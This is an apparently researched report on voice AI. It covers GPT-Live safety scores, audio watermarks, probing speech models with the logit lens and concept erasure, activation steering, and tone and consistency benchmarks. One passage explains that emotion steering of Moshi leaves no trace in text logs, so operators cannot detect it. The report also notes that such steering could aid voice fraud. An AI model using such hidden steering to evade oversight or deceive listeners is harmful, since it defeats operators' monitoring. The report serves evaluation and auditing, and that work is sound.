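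1.96² × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) / 0.06² ≈ 270 prompts

OpenAI therefore probably had fewer than about 270 prompts in that category. With so few prompts, a real six-point decline could easily go undetected.

On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 improved from 0.72 to 0.91 on the synthetic prompts but got worse on the real ones. This difference makes the result more important than its size suggests. Growing attachment to a chatbot is hard to reproduce in a synthetic prompt, and OpenAI made GPT-Live more pleasant to talk to, which may encourage reliance. At launch, the company was introducing longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance.

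OpenAI's red teamers first tested versions of the models without safety training, then did two more rounds as OpenAI added protections. Their tests included childlike voices, scams and distorted audio. OpenAI used the early findings to focus on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. It concluded that its protections were robust but published no scores from this work.

All the scores in the table come from GPT-Live with delegation, as it runs in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it. This is reasonable when that model is GPT-5.5. A developer who connects another company's model is using a combination that the July tests didn't cover, and the scores don't show how much GPT-Live and the model it delegates to each contributed to safety.

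OpenAI made the same division when it assessed severe risks. It concluded that the voice models, working alone, couldn't plausibly reach its "High" level for biological, chemical or cyber risks. They can't run code and had little access to tools of their own at launch. For delegated work, OpenAI relies on the other model's safeguards.

### GPT-Live-1.1 and Gemini 3.8 Live

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-Live-1 with GPT-Live-1.1 for some users. The new version reached ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers on 15 October and developers on 20 November, Beijing time, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026). OpenAI says it recognises letters and digits more reliably and follows instructions better. Both improvements would matter to the clinic, which needs its assistant to get doses right and to delegate questions about medicines.

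OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1. The July scores are for GPT-Live-1, so a developer who moves to the new version shouldn't assume the scores still hold. A model that follows instructions better may also follow harmful ones better, and the drop in the emotional reliance score shows that a new voice model can improve in most categories and get worse in another.

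Google released its nearest equivalent five days after OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers. *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe* (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026) presents three audio models for developers: Gemini 3.8 Live, a version called Extended Thinking, and Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. The names suggest that Google divides the work differently from OpenAI, with longer reasoning as a version of the live model and transcription as a separate product. But they don't show whether Extended Thinking writes readable reasoning before it speaks, or whether a transcript from a live call reflects how the live model interpreted the speech. A developer choosing between the two companies would need to test both points, particularly after the earlier report of a Gemini Live transcript that was completely wrong while the reply was right.

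### Audio watermarks

On 31 July 2026, OpenAI announced that supported audio from GPT-Live now carries a SynthID watermark. SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed, adds a pattern to the sound that software can detect but listeners aren't meant to notice. OpenAI's public tool can check an audio file for the company's signals, and developers can build the same check into their own software.

A watermark records where audio came from. Suppose a patient publishes a clip in which a voice says, "Take fifty milligrams tonight," and claims that it came from the clinic's assistant. If the tool finds the watermark, that is good evidence that an OpenAI model produced the voice, but it doesn't show that the clinic's assistant said those words to this patient. Someone could have asked GPT-Live to say the sentence in a different conversation, and the watermark would be just as genuine. A missing watermark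 wouldn't prove that a person was speaking, because the clip might predate watermarking or come from another company's model.

To settle the dispute, the clinic would need its own recording of the call. OpenAI advises developers to keep each session's ID with their record of the user and the conversation, which would let the clinic find the right recording.

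## An experiment on whether speech models transcribe internally

OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether GPT-Live writes its words before it speaks them. When a model's weights are public, researchers can look for text inside the network, even if the model displays none. Billa (2026) did this in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* for models that take in speech and answer in writing, to find out whether they use the sound of the voice or in effect transcribe the speech and work from the words, as a cascade does.

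### Why the language model has to be the same

If a speech model and a cascade use different language models, they may disagree because the speech model used information in the audio that the transcript lacks, or because the two language models reason differently. Billa therefore built a separate cascade for each open speech model, joining the recogniser Whisper to that speech model's own language model. Ultravox's cascade used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-Audio's used Qwen2-7B, and Phi-4-Multimodal's used Phi-4-mini.

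Gemini 2.0 Flash was available only as an online service, so Billa compared it with a "strong" cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B. A "weak" cascade paired the same language model with a smaller Whisper.

Matching removes most of the problem, but perhaps not all of it. If a developer trained the language model further on speech, that training may have changed how it reasons, and the speech model could disagree with its matched cascade for that reason alone.

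Four of the six tasks can be done from the words alone. In these, synthetic voices read out trivia questions, news items to sort into four topics (AG News), film reviews to judge as positive or negative (SST-2), and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA). The other two use actors' voices from television, and the model has to name the emotion (MELD) or detect sarcasm (MUStARD).

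Billa's condition for the first group is I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0, meaning that once the transcript T is known, the audio A adds almost no information about the right answer Y. Under this condition, a speech model that works like a cascade should give the same answers as its cascade, including the same wrong ones.

### How often the two systems agree

Equal scores can hide different mistakes, so Billa compared individual answers. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

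κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two systems use the four news topics equally often, they will agree on 25 per cent of items by chance. If they agree on 95 per cent, κ is (0.95 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.93.

| Task | Ultravox and its cascade | Qwen2-Audio and its cascade |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic) | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.78 | between 0.54 and 0.85 |
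| MELD (emotion) | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| MUStARD (sarcasm) | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Billa calls Ultravox nearly equivalent to its cascade. This description fits the news items best, because the strong and weak cascades agreed with each other at 0.93 to 0.98 on tasks of this kind. On sentiment, a κ of 0.75 means that Ultravox and its cascade disagreed on about one review in eight, if both answers are equally common. Matching the language model still made a large difference. On CommonsenseQA, Ultravox's agreement with the strong cascade, which uses a different language model, was only 0.65.

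The shared mistakes are stronger evidence. When Ultravox and its cascade both misclassified a news item, they chose the same wrong topic 96 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. In 81 per cent of these cases the transcription was correct, so the error came from the language model's reasoning. In other cases, both systems made the same speech recognition error. For example, both replaced "mountie" with "Amante" in one question, which removed the clue pointing to Canada, and both answered New York instead of Toronto.

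Qwen2-Audio behaved differently from its cascade, and giving both the same language model barely changed that. But its accuracy on sarcasm was 52.8 per cent, hardly better than guessing, so it was probably making different mistakes rather than using tone better. The best sign of a benefit from audio is Gemini's 68.1 per cent on sarcasm, against 60.0 for the strong cascade, although those two systems have different language models.

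Billa also added a babble of other voices to the recordings. At 0 decibels, where the babble is as loud as the speaker, Gemini's accuracy on sentiment fell from 90.4 to 80.2 per cent, while the strong cascade lost only 2.6 percentage points. Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead of the cascade to 5.6 points behind, and the "up to 7.6%" in Billa's abstract is the sum of those two figures, not the final gap. Billa attributes the cascade's smaller loss to Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied audio. Gemini 2.0 Flash is much older than Gemini 4 Live, and newer models may cope better with noise.

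### Reading a layer with the logit lens

Billa examined Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio directly because agreement between answers doesn't show what happens inside a model. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which produces a state at every position. In these models, a state is a list of about 4,000 numbers. After the last layer, an output step turns the state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

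The logit lens applies that output step to an earlier layer, as if the model were about to produce a word there:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the layer's state, norm rescales it, W is the model's own output table with one row per token, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. Suppose a patient asks for "fifteen" milligrams, and the state at that point gives "fifteen" a score of 5, "fifty" a score of 4 and every other token a negligible score. The lens then gives "fifteen" a probability of 73 per cent and "fifty" 27 per cent.

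The method needs no training. However, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how language models choose between scripts, points out that readings from early layers can be unreliable because the model's training prepares only the final state for the output step.

Billa ran the lens on 1,000 recordings and counted how many of the tokens it produced also occurred in the transcript, in any order.

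| Layer | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 24 | 14.9% | 13.5% |
| 28 | 17.4% | 22.6% |
| 31 (last) | 34.2% | 21.8% |

Neither model displays a transcript, but words from the recording appear in the lens readings. The readings are rough. For a passage containing "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the lens on Ultravox gave "the House of Commons in July". Qwen2-Audio's readings were fragments in several languages.

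To test how useful this text was, Billa gave Ultravox's last-layer readings to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B and asked it the same questions. On news topics, its answers closely matched Ultravox's (κ = 0.94), since a few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify the topic. On sentiment, κ was only 0.14, and the copy was right 51.3 per cent of the time, compared with 84.2 per cent for Ultravox. Billa explains that a noisy reading easily loses negations and intensifiers. An inspector who read the clinic's calls this way might learn that a patient was asking about tablets, but not whether the doctor had said to take them or to stop.

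### Erasing information to see what fails

The lens can show that words are present, but the model might not use them. Concept erasure tests this by removing one kind of information from the states while the model runs. Suppose a state has only two numbers, and the first is higher for loud speech. A loud recording gives (3, 7) and a quiet one (1, 7). Setting the first number to zero turns both into (0, 7), so the rest of the network receives the same input for each. If the model then fails at a task, it was relying on the erased information for that task.

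Billa used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which finds the combinations of numbers, or directions, that allow a linear classifier to predict a concept, and removes them while changing as little else as possible. Billa applied it at nine layers at once. To erase text, Billa removed 159 directions that predict the first word of a recording. As controls, Billa removed 159 random directions and, separately, the two directions that predict pitch and loudness.

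| Ultravox's accuracy after erasing | News topics | Sentiment | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 82.9% | 86.1% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| random directions | 78.9% | 84.6% | 18.9% | 51.2% |
| pitch and loudness | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.7% | 53.2% |

Qwen2-Audio also fell to zero on every task after text erasure. Billa concludes that both models need an internal text representation to do the tasks.

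The zeros are too low to prove that, because a model that had lost the user's words but could still answer would get about half the sentiment questions right by guessing. A model that scores 0.0 per cent must have stopped giving usable answers. The erasure continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have damaged the writing as well as the internal transcript. A narrower erasure, based on the sequence of characters in the speech, left Ultravox at 63.8 per cent on sentiment. The experiment shows that both models depend on directions that carry text, but it doesn't isolate the user's words.

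### Tone that stays in the model but doesn't reach the answer

Billa also trained probes, which are simple programs that predict a property of the recording from a layer's state. Loudness remained easy to predict up to the last layer of both models, and pitch remained partly predictable. Yet erasing both lowered Ultravox's score by only 3.1 points on emotion and 4.0 on sarcasm. Billa takes this as evidence that the model keeps paralinguistic information without using it. The emotion result is hard to interpret because random erasure lowered the score far more.

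Peng and Nuchged (2026) provide better evidence in *Represented but Ignored*. They used recordings with the same or nearly the same words but different intonation. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, a probe could separate questions from statements perfectly, but the model answered "statement" for every recording unless the researchers described the intonation in writing. In seven of the eleven combinations of model and test, the information was present but the model used it only partly or not at all when answering.

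Peng and Nuchged then changed the states in one layer of Qwen2.5-Omni by adding a multiple of the average difference between the states for angry and neutral recordings. The share of angry recordings that the model labelled as angry rose from 36.6 to 100 per cent. In such tests, a large enough multiple also made the models mislabel some recordings of the opposite kind. The signal can therefore influence the answer, but amplifying it biases the answer and doesn't restore accurate labelling.

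Training may explain part of the neglect. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) recovered the speaking style from Qwen2-Audio's last layer about 79 per cent of the time, but the model named the style correctly in only 19.7 per cent of cases. Qwen2.5-Omni, which has a similar audio encoder but was also trained to produce speech, named it correctly in 53.7 per cent. Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference to that speech training. However, the two models also connect the encoder to the language model differently, so the comparison doesn't establish that speech training is the cause.

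A speech model's internal states can contain sensitive information even if the model doesn't use it. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) reports that a probe on Ultravox's last layer identified speakers 22 times more often than chance. A clinic that stored internal states for later audits would also be storing clues to its patients' identities, even if the model never referred to them.

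### Words inside models that produce speech

The models in Billa's study answer in writing, so they have to produce text anyway. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, studied models that can continue speech directly with more speech tokens. Their developers had trained them on sentences that switch between spoken and written words, but had never trained them to transcribe.

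In one model with 3 billion parameters, the logit lens favoured speech tokens in the first layers, text tokens from about layer 2 to layer 25, and speech tokens again at the end. For 282 short spoken prompts, such as "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the lens's ten most likely tokens included the word being spoken 61.9 per cent of the time, compared with 71.7 per cent for 2,100 recordings of natural speech. The correct answer, such as "London" for the prompt above, appeared before it was spoken for 41.6 per cent of prompts.

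The counting rule is lenient, because a word counts if it appears in the lens's top ten at any layer and at any point while someone is saying it. But unrelated words of similar frequency appeared there much less often, so the lenient rule alone does not explain the result.

Whether a speech model transcribes internally also depends on its training. Sternberg and colleagues trained their own versions and found the spoken word in 48.8 per cent of cases when the model started from a text model and a third of its training data mixed speech and writing within sentences. Without the mixed sentences, the figure was 3.8 per cent. When they trained a text model further on speech alone, it was 0.2 per cent. An inspector therefore can't assume that every speech model contains readable words, and is unlikely to find them in a model like GSLM2, which was trained only on sound.

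The lens can also recover some of the user's side of a conversation, for which Moshi and PersonaPlex have no text stream. In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026), Chang, Chang and colleagues applied it to PersonaPlex while a user asked about the "pros and cons" of energy sources. In middle layers, the lens decoded "pro" after the user said "their" and "cons" after the user said "and". The model's own text stream contained mostly padding during this time.

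In a dispute about a dose, the lens may show whether the speech model itself leaned towards "fifteen" or "fifty", which a separate recogniser can't show. But a word in the reading may be one the model predicted and the caller never said, or only part of a longer word. Sternberg and colleagues found "king" as a partial reading of "kingdom", and "line" where the speaker had said "lime". The readings also don't prove that the model acted on these words, because the researchers didn't change the internal words and observe the effect.

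Both methods require access to a model's weights and to its internal states while it runs. Billa couldn't apply either one to Gemini, and a clinic that rents GPT-Live couldn't apply them to its calls, though OpenAI could.

### Steering a model while it speaks

Activation steering uses the same access to change behaviour. Researchers average a layer's states over examples with some property, subtract the average over examples without it, and add the difference to the states while the model runs:

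v = mean(states with the property) − mean(states without it)

new state = old state + α × v

The number α sets the strength. The weights stay the same, so no retraining is necessary.

Chang and colleagues used this to help full-duplex models handle interruptions. They found that after a user interrupted PersonaPlex, its internal states took about 0.6 seconds to switch from predicting the model's own speech to predicting the user's, so the model could miss the start of the interruption. Their test has 100 questions in which the first word is essential, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" When the user started to speak, the researchers added the average difference between listening and speaking states to the model's internal states. They did this for three frames, about a quarter of a second, at decreasing strength.

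| Model | Measure | No interruption | Interruption | Interruption with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | Correct answer | 49% | 28% | 45% |
| PersonaPlex | Reply names the first word | 74% | 40% | 72% |
| Moshi | Correct answer | 43% | 22% | 34% |
| Moshi | Reply names the first word | 67% | 29% | 64% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | Correct answer | 10% | 3% | 17% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | Reply names the first word | 29% | 16% | 24% |

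The gains are large, though PersonaPlex's are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers tuned the steering layer and strength on the same benchmark. On a broader test of interruptions, steering made no clear difference. Steering at the wrong moments lowered the quality of the replies, and more frequent false triggers lowered it further, so a noisy phone line could be a problem.

Emotion is a more common target, especially in synthesisers. In *CoCoEmo*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) worked with two synthesisers in which a language model picks speech tokens and a second module turns them into sound. They gave an emotional voice sample to one module at a time and found that the language model had much more influence on pitch and loudness than the second module, so they steered the language model.

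The hardest test used sentences whose words suggested a different emotion from the one the researchers wanted. In the synthesiser CosyVoice2, steering raised the average probability that a classifier gave to the intended emotion from 0.20 to 0.50. With a written instruction, it was 0.44. Steering barely changed the voice's similarity to the original speaker's, and the word error rate fell from 9.2 to 8.7 per cent. In IndexTTS2, the probability rose from 0.32 to 0.68, but the word error rate also rose, from 5.1 to 6.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues warn that the method could make voice fraud more persuasive.

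Moshi was much harder to steer. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) built directions from 800 acted recordings per emotion and added them at three layers in every frame. To keep the words constant, Kuli forced 720 neutral sentences into Moshi's text stream for the model to speak. An automatic classifier scored the emotion from 0 to 1, and Whisper transcribed the speech.

| Emotion added | Its score before | Its score after | Strongest other emotion after | Word error rate |
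|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 24.3% |
| Anger | 0.00 | 0.18 | happiness, 0.33 | 32.2% |
| Happiness | 0.16 | 0.48 | surprise, 0.28 | 61.8% |
| Sadness | 0.04 | 0.65 | happiness, 0.04 | 51.4% |
| Surprise | 0.00 | 0.14 | happiness, 0.46 | 71.5% |

Only the sadness direction worked well, and even it doubled the word error rate. Random directions of the same size had little effect on emotion or word errors, so the changes came from the emotion directions. The directions for anger, happiness and surprise pointed almost the same way. When Kuli removed half of what they had in common, anger's score rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and its word error rate fell to 22.6 per cent, but surprise got worse. Kuli tested a compressed version of Moshi and used no human listeners, who might judge the emotions differently.

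The first row is also evidence that Moshi's text controls its speech, a question raised earlier. Moshi spoke most of the words correctly, and it could hardly have done so without following the text, because no conversation had led up to these sentences. Compression and Whisper's transcription mistakes probably account for some of the 24.3 per cent error rate.

In the other rows, the text stream contained the same sentences, so an operator couldn't tell from a text log that anyone had steered the model. The operator would need to log the direction, the layers and the strength, as well as the audio. That record would be harder to review than a written voice prompt such as the one for Qwen's Talker, because each direction is a list of 4,096 numbers per layer. The file name may also be misleading, since the classifier scored the speech from Kuli's "angry" direction as more happy than angry.

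## Tests of tone and of consistency over a conversation

Kuli changed Moshi's voice by altering its internal states, which few operators can do. Most have to ask the model for a manner of speaking or rely on it to choose one that suits the situation. *OmniACBench* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on omni-modal models, which take in text, images and speech and can answer aloud.

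### One sentence, two deliveries

Each of the benchmark's 3,559 items has a written script, a spoken instruction and an image. The script gives the words to say, the instruction specifies which aspect of the voice to adjust, and the image shows how to adjust it. The material is synthetic, and the researchers removed scripts whose wording revealed the right delivery.

Suppose the script is "The tablets are on the kitchen table" and the instruction asks for a speed that suits the picture. Two of the benchmark's image descriptions call for different readings of that sentence:

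| Picture | Right delivery | Time for seven words | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pot boiling over | fast | 2.0 s | 210 words a minute |
| An elderly person | slow | 3.0 s | 140 words a minute |

The benchmark scores speed as the average for the "fast" items minus the average for the "slow" ones. This pair alone would score 70, close to the 65.9 that five human readers achieved. A model that took 2.5 seconds for both readings would score 0. The text is identical in every case, so a text filter that approved one reading would approve them all.

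The other features are whispering, emotion, accent, timbre (here, the apparent age and sex of the voice), and the pronunciation of words such as "bow" that can be said in two ways.

### How eight models scored

Three of the eight models, Qwen3-Omni 30B and Qwen2.5-Omni 7B and 3B, use a Thinker–Talker design. MGM-Omni 7B has a similar split between a "brain" and a "mouth". InteractiveOmni (8B and 4B) has a built-in speech decoder, and Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni combines special speech-generation tokens with a synthesis stage. MiniCPM-o 4.5 links its language model to its speech decoder through hidden states, and the decoder alternates text and speech tokens.

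| Feature | Score | Reference | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Other seven models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Words a minute, fast minus slow | 65.9 | 6.4 | −2.8 to 0.9 | – |
| Whispering | Share detected as whispers | 96.8% | 1.7% | 0 to 1.7% | – |
| Pronunciation | Phoneme error rate (lower is better) | 1.21 | 5.46 | 6.46 to 21.97 | – |
| Emotion | Share classified as intended | 89.4% | 21.4% | 14.6 to 19.1% | 16.7% |
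| Accent | Share classified as intended | 97.3% | 39.3% | 28.7 to 36.6% | 33.3% |
| Timbre | Share classified as intended | 96.7% | 24.7% | 24.3 to 25.3% | 25.0% |

The reference figures for speed, whispering and pronunciation come from human readers. For emotion, accent and timbre, they are the scoring classifier's accuracy on recordings it hadn't trained on.

The timbre scores suggest that several models never changed their voice. Of the 596 timbre items, 147 require a younger woman's voice, so a model that always sounded like a younger woman would score 24.66 per cent. Three models scored exactly that. Two others scored 25.17 per cent (150/596), which is what a model would score if it always sounded like a younger man or always like an elderly woman.

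Four of the eight models scored below chance on emotion, although Kim and colleagues write that most stay above it. With 597 items, luck alone can move a score about three points either way, so only MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored clearly above chance.

The models often got the words wrong too. Their word error rates ranged from 1.04 to 5.96, compared with 0.05 for people. A rate above 1 means a model made more errors than the script has words, which is possible only if it added words. Comparing a transcript with the script would catch this failure. The added speech probably also inflated the phoneme error rates, so those rates are weak evidence about pronunciation.

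### Why the models failed

The models could do each step on its own. They read the script with error rates of 0.09 to 0.14 when given nothing else, and picked the right manner of speaking 92 to 98 per cent of the time when given only the image and a multiple-choice question. Kim and colleagues then made the full task easier in stages, replacing the spoken instruction with writing, the image with a description, and finally both. In the easiest version, the instruction stated the manner of speaking, for example "as fast as possible".

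Even then, no model could control its timbre, and most couldn't control their accent or whisper. The Qwen models changed speed when told to but not when they had to work out the right speed from a description. MiniCPM-o 4.5 could work it out from a written description, but did worse when the same information came as speech or an image.

The easiest version is the most relevant to an operator such as a clinic, which knows what tone it wants and can ask for it. Direct instructions raised MiniCPM-o 4.5's accent score from 41.7 to 73.3 per cent on a smaller set of items, but its emotion score reached only 34.2 per cent. Qwen3-Omni's emotion score rose from 19.2 to 24.2 per cent. The harder version also tests some conventions that a clinic might not want, such as responding to a picture of the Sydney Opera House in an Australian accent.

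Kim and colleagues trained probes to find where the information was lost. In Qwen3-Omni, a probe could predict the intended delivery from the Thinker's states but did no better than chance in the Talker. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, a probe could still read the information in the speech decoder. The researchers suggest that closer links between hidden states may help with tone, but this is only a hypothesis because the two models differ in many other ways. If it is right, improving tone may reduce control through text, since hidden states made Qwen2.5-Omni's replies harder to edit. Qwen3-Omni's operators can at least write a separate prompt for the Talker.

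### Measuring tone

Acoustic measurement works well for simple properties. OmniACBench counts a recording as whispered if fewer than 30 per cent of its frames have a detectable pitch, because the vocal folds barely vibrate in a whisper. This rule accepted 90.8 per cent of whispers and 0.2 per cent of normal recordings in an existing collection of expressive speech, but it can't establish whether a whisper was appropriate.

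Emotion has no such simple measure, so researchers train classifiers on labelled recordings. Five people checked 1,040 of OmniACBench's clips, and their accuracy was always within 2.3 percentage points of the classifier's. But two judges can have the same average and still disagree about individual clips. In *Style Amnesia*, Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025) compared different classifiers with human listeners clip by clip. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 for accent but only 0.48 for emotion.

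Human listeners are the usual standard, but they disagree as well. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026), two people judged whether the tone of 180 recordings matched the words, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.46. An auditor would have to make the same judgement about an "Of course" spoken with contempt.

People judge tone much better with context. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, asked seven independent listeners to hear a single sentence and choose which of two replies suited the user's tone. They were right 54 to 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Four independent listeners who heard a whole conversation and had to notice when the user became frustrated scored 88 to 94 per cent. Auditors should therefore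 listen to the whole call rather than a clip.

Audio-capable language models are cheaper but less reliable judges. In *ParaPairAudioBench*, Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026) asked judges which of two recordings better fitted a description, such as "whispering" or "elderly". Most tests also allowed a tie.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five features | 79.2% | 61.5% | 46.4% |
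| Speaking style, same words in both recordings | 86.0% | 83.8% | 66.2% |
| Speaking style, different words | 85.3% | 36.6% | 26.4% |
| Speaking style, correct answer is a tie | 85.3% | 18.0% | 3.8% |

When the words differed, the models' accuracy fell sharply, evidently because the wording influenced their judgement of the voice. They also tended to pick a winner when there was a tie.

In Miller and colleagues' conversation test, no model scored above 54.5 per cent. On single sentences, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 65.3 per cent, and only when the prompt told it to attend to tone. It scored 91.0 per cent when given both versions of the user's sentence and asked to match each to a reply. It could therefore distinguish the two versions, but often failed to use the difference when judging one recording alone. An operator might get better results by giving the judge a reference recording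 of the same sentence in an approved tone.

Bias in model judges can also distort the scores. Huo and colleagues found that model judges chose happy speech over neutral speech 53 per cent of the time, while people did so 41 per cent of the time. A clinic that tuned its assistant to score well with such a judge could end up with a voice too cheerful for its patients.

The judges vary so much in ability that an operator should test a particular model before relying on it. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026), accuracy at identifying emotions from sound, with eight to choose from, ranged from near chance to 68 per cent.

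### Keeping a tone for four turns

A model that starts in the right tone may not keep it. Lin and colleagues told five models to use one style throughout a conversation, such as sad, fast or quiet, and scored four replies in each of 1,000 conversations per model. If r₁ to r₄ are the percentages of first, second, third and fourth replies in the requested style, the degradation is:

D = [max(r₁ − r₂, 0) + max(r₁ − r₃, 0) + max(r₁ − r₄, 0)] / 3

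If a model sounds sad in 90 per cent of first replies, then in 60, 50 and 40 per cent of the next three, its degradation, the average drop from the first reply, is (30 + 40 + 50) / 3, or 40 points. The measured degradation for sadness was 65.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 26.7 for GPT-4o and 21.3 for Gemini Live.

A cascade lost at most 3.0 points on any emotion, but its synthesiser received the style instruction again at every turn. This makes the comparison unfair to the other models. It also shows a practical advantage of a cascade, because software can attach the same instruction to every reply.

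The models could still recall their instructions. GPT-4o mini could restate the instruction to sound sad every time the researchers asked, and making it do so before each reply cut the degradation from 65.3 to 30.3 points. A transcript of such a call would show the model restating the instruction, even where the voice didn't follow it.

Lin and colleagues also found that most models followed a style instruction less well when it was in the system message, where an operator would normally put it, than when it was in the user's first message. When the instruction was to sound sad, moving it to the system message lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate in the first reply by about 50 per cent.

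Text can provide some clues to a loss of tone, because the wording often became less emotional when the voices stopped sounding angry or sad. There are no such clues in neutral sentences, such as the offer of an appointment.

### The sales conversations

Losing track of a conversation is a different failure, because it shows in the words. Tam, Chang and Chen (2026) tested for it in *The Context Trap*, a paper for the IWSDS workshop on spoken dialogue, using 500 sales conversations that move from small talk to a task such as finding a restaurant. The conversations averaged about 20 turns, and the paper reports scores for the first ten rounds.

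Three open models each ran in two modes. In end-to-end mode, the model took in speech and replied in speech. In modular mode, Whisper transcribed the customer's speech, the same model replied in text, and a separate synthesiser, Sesame-1B, read the reply aloud. Whisper then transcribed all the spoken replies, and a language model rated them from 0 to 100 for naturalness and consistency. The table gives the consistency scores.

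| Model and mode | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, end-to-end | 57.0 | 27.4 | 26.6 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, modular | 84.3 | 75.6 | 75.9 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, end-to-end | 79.4 | 68.9 | 71.6 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, modular | 91.0 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
| MiMo-Audio, end-to-end | 84.1 | 75.9 | 69.6 | 74.0 |
| MiMo-Audio, modular | 72.6 | 71.6 | 64.5 | 70.0 |

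Tam and colleagues' scores only partly support their conclusion that end-to-end models consistently do worse and deteriorate severely while modular systems stay stable. The severe deterioration happened in the smallest model, mostly by the third round. The modular systems also declined somewhat, and MiMo-Audio did better end-to-end than in modular form.

Architecture alone therefore can't explain the gap. It was 46.9 points for the 3B Qwen model and 16.5 for the 7B one, so size probably matters. MiMo-Audio also has about 7 billion parameters, but its gap ran in the opposite direction, which points to differences in training or design details. The researchers leave open whether architecture or training data is responsible.

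Misunderstanding was the most consistent weakness. On a scale where 100 is complete failure, all three models scored 10 to 12 when run end-to-end and 2 to 4 in modular form. Audio quality, as measured by a separate model, changed little over the conversation, so poor speech synthesis wasn't the cause.

A safety filter would pass most of these replies, since repeating a question about restaurants is harmless. A text check that compared each reply with the earlier conversation could catch them.

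Vesessook and Ruangtanusak (2026), in *SCB*, found a similar difference between larger and smaller models. They gave speech systems maths problems either all at once or one fact at a time. GPT-4o Realtime scored 5.0 points lower when the facts were spread out, and GPT-4o Mini Realtime scored 25.3 points lower. A cascade from the researchers' own company, which summarises the conversation at each turn, scored 77.5 per cent both ways. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove cascades are better, because the systems differ in every component.

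### What newer models have changed

*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (November 2026) provides the strongest evidence that direct speech input need not harm a conversation. It builds on *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a set of recorded conversations that test whether a model remembers earlier details, keeps following lasting instructions, stays consistent with itself and handles spoken corrections. The newer study tested six models on 354 conversations in ten languages, with the user's turns supplied either as accurate transcripts or as speech. In another version, only the user's latest turn stayed as audio, and each model's own transcripts replaced the earlier ones. The table shows how often the final reply met every requirement.

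| Model | All transcripts | All speech | Earlier turns transcribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 60.9% | 60.2% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0% | 54.4% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| Doubao Seed Lite | 48.4% | 42.4% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3.5 Omni | 40.1% | 38.1% | 39.8% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 64.0% | 32.4% | 52.5% |

Qwen3.8 Omni scored almost as well in speech as from transcripts, while Meta's Muse-Spark fell from first place to last. Qwen3.8 Omni still failed, in speech, about 12 per cent of the memory requirements it had met from transcripts, but gains on other items offset much of that loss. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but they have published their code.

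Transcribing the earlier turns recovered 20.1 points for Muse-Spark, while transcribing only the latest turn recovered 6.2. This may be because the earlier turns contain more audio. According to Scale AI's *AudioMultiChallenge* leaderboard page, scores stay stable from three to eight turns but fall as the total length of the user's audio grows. For models with this weakness, replacing earlier audio with transcripts could improve both the replies and the operator's control.

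End-to-end models have also improved on the original English benchmark. GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 34.7 per cent with audio output, and a later Scale AI leaderboard lists GPT-Realtime-2 at 48.5 per cent. Siegel, writing for Scale AI, reported 51.2 per cent for a cascade based on GPT-5, well above most speech models at the time. The delay of two to five seconds that Tam and colleagues give for modular systems is also out of date. They took it from earlier work rather than measuring it, and Eleven Realtime is much faster, at least on simple questions.

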